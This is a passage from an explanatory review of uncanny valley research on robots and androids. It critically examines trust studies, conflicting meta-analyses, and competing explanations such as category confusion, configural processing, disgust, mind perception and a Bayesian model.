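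People sent less money to moderately humanlike robots than to mechanical ones, and sent the most to the most humanlike. But the valley in trust disappeared when the researchers looked only at unemotional faces, and Discover reports that it did not appear with the digitally composed faces. Facial expressions may therefore have caused it, since a smile is a reason to expect a partner to share, whether the partner is a robot or a person. Mathur interprets the results to mean that trust depends more on context than likability does.

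Later work has not produced a clear answer. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) review 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust in robots, avatars and other artificial agents. Many found that uncanniness reduces trust, while others found no effect. Several failed to make their agents uncanny, so they cannot show how uncanniness affects trust.

Most of the studies used still pictures or imagined situations and asked people how much they trusted the agent, which is a poor substitute for watching what people do. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a humanlike adviser, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

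### Pooling the studies

Two meta-analyses from 2022 seem to contradict each other. Diel and colleagues, including MacDorman, combined 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect. Mara and colleagues combined 49 studies and found no valley.

Diel's team expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The average over 247 effects was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. This average excludes two outliers, both strong effects in the opposite direction, but including them lowers it only to 0.95.

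Selective publication is a bigger concern. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which happens when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. When the team dropped the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68. That may still be too high, because the analysis left out 26 eligible studies that reported too little information, mainly about results that were not significant.

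The average also combines the descent with the ascent. Where Diel and colleagues could separate them, the ascent was 1.34 and the descent, which distinguishes Mori's curve from a steady slope, was only 0.64. They suggest that anything human scores higher on questions about warmth and likability, which would exaggerate the ascent and mask some of the descent.

For 93 of the 249 effects, they could not separate the two sides, usually because the original paper did not report averages and standard deviations. In such cases they could use an overall F test, which measures whether several averages differ by more than chance would lead one to expect. Their formulas for converting F into an effect size simplify to

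d = 2√(F × df₁ / df₂),

where df₁ and df₂ depend on the number of conditions and participants, and a small correction turns d into g. F is a ratio of two variances, so it is never negative, and neither is d.

F also doesn't depend on the order of the averages. Suppose people's average liking is 40 for a mechanical robot, 20 for an android and 60 for a human, which is a valley. If the averages were 20, 40 and 60 instead, they would form a steady slope, but with the same variability, F and d would not change.

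The experiment with Ishiguro and his android copy shows how misleading this can be. Bartneck and colleagues reported F(2,60) = 0.614 for likability and took it as evidence against the valley, but the formula converts it to a positive effect of 0.29. An F of 1, roughly what chance produces when all the true averages are equal, would give 0.37. A converted effect supports the valley only if the averages are also shown to form one.

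For the same reason, the team's analysis of p-values does not establish whether the valley exists. It indicated that selective publication alone could not explain the significant results, but a steady slope with no valley would also produce genuine significant results.

Many of the studies also varied something other than human likeness. The largest effects, averaging 1.46, came from studies that distorted faces, for example by changing their proportions. People may find a deformed face disturbing without finding it less human. Studies that compared existing robots, characters and people are closer to Mori's question, and their effects averaged 1.20. But only three of these studies standardised their pictures for things like size and viewing angle. Their average was 0.82, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.77, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

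Mara and colleagues included only studies in which people saw real robots, live or in pictures or videos, and rated them on the Godspeed scales for human likeness and likability. They plotted the resulting 131 robot evaluations on Mori's two axes. Likability rose with human likeness until about 75% of the way up the human-likeness scale, then levelled off.

Little data supports the plateau. A third of the evaluations were of one robot, NAO, a small and clearly robotic humanoid. Almost no average human-likeness scores were above 3.5 on the five-point scale. A score of 3.5 is 62.5% of the way up the scale, and Lay and colleagues read Mori's curve as starting to fall at 60 to 65%. The data therefore end at about the point where the fall should begin, so Mara and colleagues say they can neither confirm nor reject it.

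They are less cautious about movement, concluding that Mori's claim about it "must be rejected". Moving robots seemed more human than still ones but no more likable, and movement did not change the shape of the curve. But only 19 of the evaluations were of still robots, and the people coding the studies often disagreed at first about whether a robot had moved. More importantly, the data contain no valley, so they can't be used to test whether movement deepens one.

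The two meta-analyses are therefore compatible. Diel's team mostly pooled experiments designed to produce the effect, often with androids, morphs or distorted faces. Mara's team pooled evaluations of robots commonly used in laboratories, which are mostly too mechanical to test the drop in Mori's curve.

The 182-face curve is harder to reconcile with Mara's data. Its low point is at 38% of the human-likeness scale. The typical robot in Mara's data scored 2.61 on a five-point scale, which is 40% of the way up, yet people liked most of those robots. The likely explanation is again that people rate a robot by comparing it with whatever else they see. A person who meets only NAO may give it a middling score for having a head, arms and legs, but the same robot would look far more mechanical in a set that included androids and 60 real people. If so, a score of about 40% puts a robot near Mori's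 first peak in Mara's data but in the valley in Mathur's.

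## Why would almost-human figures repel people?

The 182-face study locates the low point of liking, so its results can be used to test one of the oldest explanations of the valley, which predicts where that point should be.

### Confusion about what a figure is

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch traced uncanny feelings to doubt about what something is, for example whether it is alive. Applied to robots, the idea is that an almost-human face brings both "human" and "robot" to mind, and that the effort of choosing between them is unpleasant. This is plausible because people tend to like things that are easy to process. If it is right, people should most dislike the faces that are hardest to categorise, those at the category boundary, which half of viewers call "human" and half call "robot".

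Yamada, Kawabe and Ihaya (2012), in *Categorization difficulty is associated with negative evaluation in the "uncanny valley" phenomenon*, found this pattern in images made by blending pictures in pairs. The pictures were a real face, the cartoon character Shinji Ikari and a stuffed Charlie Brown toy. Ten people sorted the 11 images in each series into one of two categories as fast as they could, and separately rated how much they liked each image. The table shows where in each series people were slowest to sort the image, most divided over its category and liked it least, with 95% confidence intervals.

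| Series | Slowest answers (%) | Most ambiguous (%) | Lowest liking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon and toy | 48 ± 5 | 47 ± 10 | 50 ± 4 |
| Real face and toy | 35 ± 14 | 39 ± 11 | 39 ± 3 |
| Real face and cartoon | 31 ± 23 | 31 ± 7 | 36 ± 3 |

The three points are close together in every series, though in the last one the slowest point could be almost anywhere in the lower half. The same thing happened with a beagle, a cartoon Snoopy and a stuffed Snoopy, so the effect is not specific to humans.

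Kätsyri and colleagues left this result out of their count of the evidence because the dip could be an artefact of blending such different pictures. Yamada's team excluded two of the original twelve participants, who said they had judged the images by the visible morphing noise, but other participants may have used the same cue without mentioning it. Morphing studies with better-matched faces found no dip.

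In Yamada's third experiment, which used blends of two real faces, people were again slowest to categorize the blends near the middle, but the effect on liking was weak. Yamada and colleagues infer that confusion matters only when the two categories are dissimilar. But dissimilar pictures also make worse blends, so poor image quality would explain the result equally well.

Mathur and colleagues avoided this problem by using photographs. Their participants also sorted the 182 faces by clicking a "robot" or "human" button, while software recorded the path of the mouse. If someone is drawn to both answers, the mouse should stray towards the wrong button or change direction.

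Liking was lowest at −23.6 on the human-likeness scale, far from the category boundary at 42.5. Participants had little trouble classifying the faces near this low point, which they almost always called robots, and on average they did not dislike the most ambiguous faces.

The researchers also estimated how much of the effect of human likeness on liking occurs through confusion. When a face of average human likeness becomes half a standard deviation more human, they estimated a direct effect on liking of 30.0 to 32.7 points across their three main measures of confusion, and an indirect effect, through confusion, of −0.6 to 2.8 points. They conclude that confusion is not a viable explanation of the valley.

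This second analysis is weaker evidence than the location of the boundary. For one measure, confusion could account for up to 48% of the effect, based on the confidence interval. The average face also scored −12.3, to the right of the low point, so the estimates describe part of the ascent and provide little evidence about what causes the descent.

Mathur and colleagues say they cannot rule out that liking a face makes it seem more human, because they collected the mouse movements and the two sets of ratings in separate weeks. They also note that their estimates assume no unmeasured difference between the faces affects both confusion and liking, but they think such a difference is unlikely to have hidden a large role for confusion.

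It is also somewhat unclear what the mouse tracking measured. Two of the three main measures peaked at 95.3, among faces nearly indistinguishable from human ones, rather than at the category boundary. Participants may have hesitated over flawless human faces, some of which the researchers had chosen because they looked slightly artificial. But people liked the faces in this range best, the opposite of what the confusion hypothesis predicts.

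### Clashing and distorted features

Perceptual mismatch is a different explanation, although it is easy to mistake for category confusion. Two faces can look equally human overall even if one has moderately humanlike features throughout and the other has mechanical eyes in lifelike skin. Category confusion predicts the same reaction to both, because they are equally far from the category boundary, while perceptual mismatch predicts that only the second will be eerie.

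Kätsyri and colleagues compared this hypothesis with what they call the naive one, that any way of making figures more human will eventually produce a valley. Only one of eight eligible studies supported the naive hypothesis; it found prosthetic hands eerier than both mechanical and human ones. But all four eligible studies of clashing features found that such features put people off.

All four studies support the mismatch explanation, but less strongly than that count suggests. In two of them, people reacted most negatively when the eyes and the rest of the face differed most in realism. A third paired a robot's or a person's face with a synthetic or human voice and found the mismatched pairs eerier, but it used only one robot and one person. The fourth was about machines that can feel, which is a mismatch between ideas rather than visible features.

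The review also found that three of four studies supported the related hypothesis that odd features are more disturbing on humanlike faces. Greatly enlarged eyes, for instance, looked worst on the most realistic faces. This hypothesis applies only to humanlike figures, whereas the perceptual mismatch hypothesis also predicts negative reactions to an artificial face with human eyes.

A flaw might matter more on a realistic face partly because people recognise faces largely by the spacing and arrangement of their features, which psychologists call configural processing. Years of practice make people sensitive to small departures from the usual arrangement. Turning a face upside down disrupts this skill. In the Thatcher illusion, a face whose eyes and mouth have been inverted looks grotesque when the picture is upright, but not when the whole picture is turned upside down.

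Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, used this manipulation to compare nine kinds of theory. They inverted the eyes and mouths in pictures of people and cats, and the doors and windows in pictures of houses. They asked 136 online participants to rate these and several other kinds of picture for eeriness from 0 to 100. The inversions made human faces 49 points eerier, cats 31 points eerier and houses 13 points eerier. The amount of change does not explain this order, because the inversions altered a smaller share of the picture in human faces than in cats or houses. Practice might explain it, because people have seen more human faces than cat faces, and houses vary more in their layout.

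Configural processing predicted eight of the nine differences the researchers found, and category uncertainty predicted three. Configural processing did not predict that greebles, which are unfamiliar computer-generated objects, would be eerier than ordinary people, cats and houses. Both counts depend on which comparisons the researchers chose to make, as they acknowledge. They also said that category uncertainty predicted the effect of the inversions, but they did not measure whether anyone was uncertain what the pictures showed. Most importantly, the experiment included no robots, so it shows that disrupting a familiar arrangement makes it eerie, but not that this is what people react to in an android.

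Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, argue that Mori's curve is a by-product of linear relationships. They propose that distortion makes any face less appealing, and that the effect is stronger for the kinds of face people are best at processing.

An invented example shows how this could produce a valley. Suppose liking equals a starting value minus sensitivity times distortion. A toy robot with a starting value of 30, a sensitivity of 0.2 and a distortion of 20 scores 26. An android with a starting value of 60, a sensitivity of 2 and a distortion of 30 scores 0. A real person starts at 70 and has no distortion, so the score stays at 70. Liking falls from the toy robot to the android and then rises for the person, even though it declines linearly with distortion for each kind of face. This is close to MacDorman's earlier suggestion that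 the range of acceptable designs narrows as robots become more human.

Diel and Lewis tested their idea on 120 psychology students and five kinds of face: real, cartoon, drawn, computer-generated and robotic. The students first tried to recognise upright and inverted faces. A larger drop in accuracy for inverted faces indicated more specialised processing. The students then rated versions of the faces in which the researchers had moved the eyes and mouth step by step. As predicted, distortion increased uncanniness more for the kinds of face with a larger drop in accuracy.

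The researchers' model fit better than the usual cubic curve, as they claim, explaining 46% of the variation in uncanniness compared with 43%. They also call it simpler, but it was not, because the version they tested included human likeness as well as the kind of face, its distortion and the measure of specialisation. The cubic model included only human likeness, although the researchers had varied distortion on purpose.

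The students also recognised computer-generated faces about equally well upright and upside down. If people process such faces without much specialised skill, they should tolerate flaws in them, which makes it harder to explain why computer-animated people seem creepy. An earlier experiment that Diel and Lewis cite supports the expertise explanation better, because the researchers changed people's expertise directly instead of comparing kinds of face that differ in many ways. Training people on an unfamiliar kind of object made distorted examples of it seem more uncanny.

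Clashing or unusual features aren't always unpleasant, though. Diel and MacDorman point out that makeup makes some features look less realistic than the rest of the face, yet considerably increases women's attractiveness. Slightly enlarged eyes can also be attractive. A complete theory would have to explain which departures from the norm please people and which repel them.

### Disease and death

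Mori suspected that the eerie feeling comes from an instinct for self-preservation, which keeps people away from corpses and other dangers. According to the pathogen-avoidance hypothesis, people mistake an android's flaws for signs of disease, and the more human it looks, the greater the risk of infection seems. If this is right, uncanny figures should cause disgust, and people who are easily disgusted should react most strongly.

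In *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, MacDorman and Entezari (2015) tested the second prediction by showing videos of androids to at least 489 participants. Those more sensitive to "animal reminder" disgust found the androids eerier and less warm, as did those who were more anxious, more neurotic or more fundamentalist in their religious beliefs.

But the animal reminder scale measures disgust at reminders that people have mortal bodies, not disgust at germs in particular. Its items include touching a dead body, watching someone remove a glass eye, and seeing a human hand in a jar. Only three of the eight items mention disgust, and the authors think the scale probably measures fear too. Some items resemble Mori's examples, such as the prosthetic hand. The correlation may therefore show only that people who dislike detached or artificial body parts also dislike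 androids.

The study also counted people as sensitive to the valley even if they would find any machine eerie and cold. *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity* (Burleigh, 2015) argues that researchers should examine each person's pattern of responses instead of relying on group analyses. Later evidence on disgust is mixed. *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley and uncanniness* (Diel and Lewis, 2024) found that disgust predicted uncanniness for some stimuli, while fear of clowns predicted it for androids, clowns, and distorted faces and bodies.

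Villacampa, Ingram and colleagues (2019), in *Applying an implicit approach to research on the uncanny feeling*, tested whether androids evoke disgust without asking participants directly. Colombian students sorted android faces and emotional words as quickly as they could, using the same keys for both. If androids evoke disgust more than fear, people should be faster when android faces share a key with disgust words than with fear words. Data from 136 students showed no such difference, and only a slight association with moral disgust, the reaction to people who seem "sick" or "twisted". However, the test compared disgust with fear, so the result would be the same if androids evoked both equally.

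Pathogen avoidance can explain why the effect was weaker for cats, since an animal can carry disease but is less closely related to the viewer than another person is. It cannot explain the effect for houses with upside-down windows, which pose no risk of infection. Disease avoidance might still add to a more general dislike of disrupted patterns, but it would then be only part of the explanation. A related theory, that people are rejecting unfit mates, cannot explain even the results for cats.

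Androids might also repel people by reminding them of death. MacDorman and Entezari cite a 2005 study by MacDorman in which people who had seen an uncanny android showed a stronger preference for people who supported their worldview, a known reaction to thoughts of death. This is evidence that an android can bring death to mind, but not that thoughts of death make it eerie.

### Machines that seem to feel

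In 2012 the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner linked the uncanny valley to mind perception, in particular to the perception of experience, the capacity to feel. In their experiments, which Kätsyri and colleagues summarise, people were unnerved by machines with the capacity to feel and by humans without it. The experiments presented these as concepts rather than as faces of varying realism, so visible distortions cannot explain the results. Diel and MacDorman add that other researchers have reproduced the link between attributing experience to machines and finding them eerie.

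Mind perception can explain Mori's curve only if a humanlike appearance leads people to attribute feelings to a robot and those attributions make it eerie. Unlike other explanations, this one predicts that the same robot, with the same face, will become eerier if people come to believe it has feelings. If that belief makes any machine eerier, whatever it looks like, the effect is real but has little to do with human likeness. Grundke (2024) likewise separates aversion to a machine's apparent mind from the classic aversion to its appearance.

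In 2015, Wang, Lilienfeld and Rochat proposed a hypothesis that, as Mathur and colleagues describe it, people dehumanise robots in the valley much as they dehumanise human targets of prejudice. If dehumanising a robot means denying it a mind, the robot should be eerie because it seems to have too little mind, which is nearly the opposite of Gray and Wegner's explanation that machines are eerie when they seem to have too much. Both explanations could still be right, because signs of feeling may disturb viewers who see an android as a machine, while a lack of feeling may disturb those who see it as a person.

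Diel and MacDorman tested a related theory rather than mind perception itself. It holds that people find a figure eerie because they feel empathy for it while knowing that it feels nothing. More empathic participants should then find uncanny pictures eerier, but they did not (the correlation was −0.07). This is weak evidence about androids, though, because none of the pictures showed a robot.

### Combining the explanations

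Several of these explanations answer different questions and can be true together. Configural processing explains how people notice that something is wrong with an android, but not why they find it eerie instead of merely badly made. MacDorman and Entezari raise this objection to purely cognitive theories. Disease avoidance or thoughts of death could cause the eerie feeling. Diel and MacDorman suggest it might instead be a by-product of the brain's failed predictions, because realistic dolls and androids are too recent for people to have evolved a special response to them.

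Category confusion could add to the discomfort in some cases, but it cannot be the main cause if people are most repelled by faces they readily call robots.

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, nevertheless combine confusion and mismatch in one mathematical model. They assume that people have expectations about how human a typical robot and a typical person look, and that people like a figure less the more it surprises them. For a category c (robot or human) and an observed human likeness y, affinity is

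A_c(y) = −½ ln[2π(σ_c² + σ_l²)] − (y − μ_c)² / [2(σ_c² + σ_l²)].

Here μ_c is the human likeness people expect of the category, σ_c² is how uncertain that expectation is, and σ_l² is how unclearly they see the figure. Overall affinity is the average of the robot and human values, weighted by how probable each category seems.

In the simulation, people expect a value of 0 for robots and 10 for humans, with variances of 10 and 1 respectively, and σ_l² is 2. Affinity is about −2.2 for a typical robot, falls to −3.8 at a human likeness of 6, and rises to −1.5 for a typical human, forming a valley. An expanded model adds a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between how human a figure looks and how human its movements are.

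Designers can adjust four variables in the model: the figure's distance from a typical robot, the mismatch between its appearance and movement, the viewer's uncertainty about what robots look like, and the uncertainty in what the viewer sees. But without the mismatch penalty, the simulated valley is lowest almost exactly at the category boundary of about 6.3. That conflicts with the wide gap Mathur and colleagues found between the two. Mismatches could lower affinity elsewhere on the scale, but Honda's team did not test that part of the model on people.

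The researchers tested both kinds of uncertainty. In each trial, 33 adults saw a robot for seven seconds and then rated the familiarity of a robot–human morph. The researchers blurred the robot to make people's expectations vaguer and blurred the morph to make the figure less clear. Familiarity dipped at intermediate levels of human likeness, and blurring the morph made the dip shallower, as the model predicts. The increase in familiarity was significant at levels 2 to 6 of the eight tested.

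People gave the morphs higher ratings after first seeing a sharp picture of a robot than after seeing a blurred one, and this effect did not vary significantly with the morph's human likeness. This contradicted the prediction that blurring would make intermediate morphs more familiar, because vaguer expectations would let a wider range of figures pass as a robot.

The successful prediction could also have a simpler explanation. Blurring a morph hides its blending flaws, and it would also hide a clash between realistic skin and mechanical eyes. Either effect could make the dip shallower even if the model were wrong. Repeating the experiment with photographs of real robots would rule out blending flaws as the explanation, but not the clash between skin and eyes.
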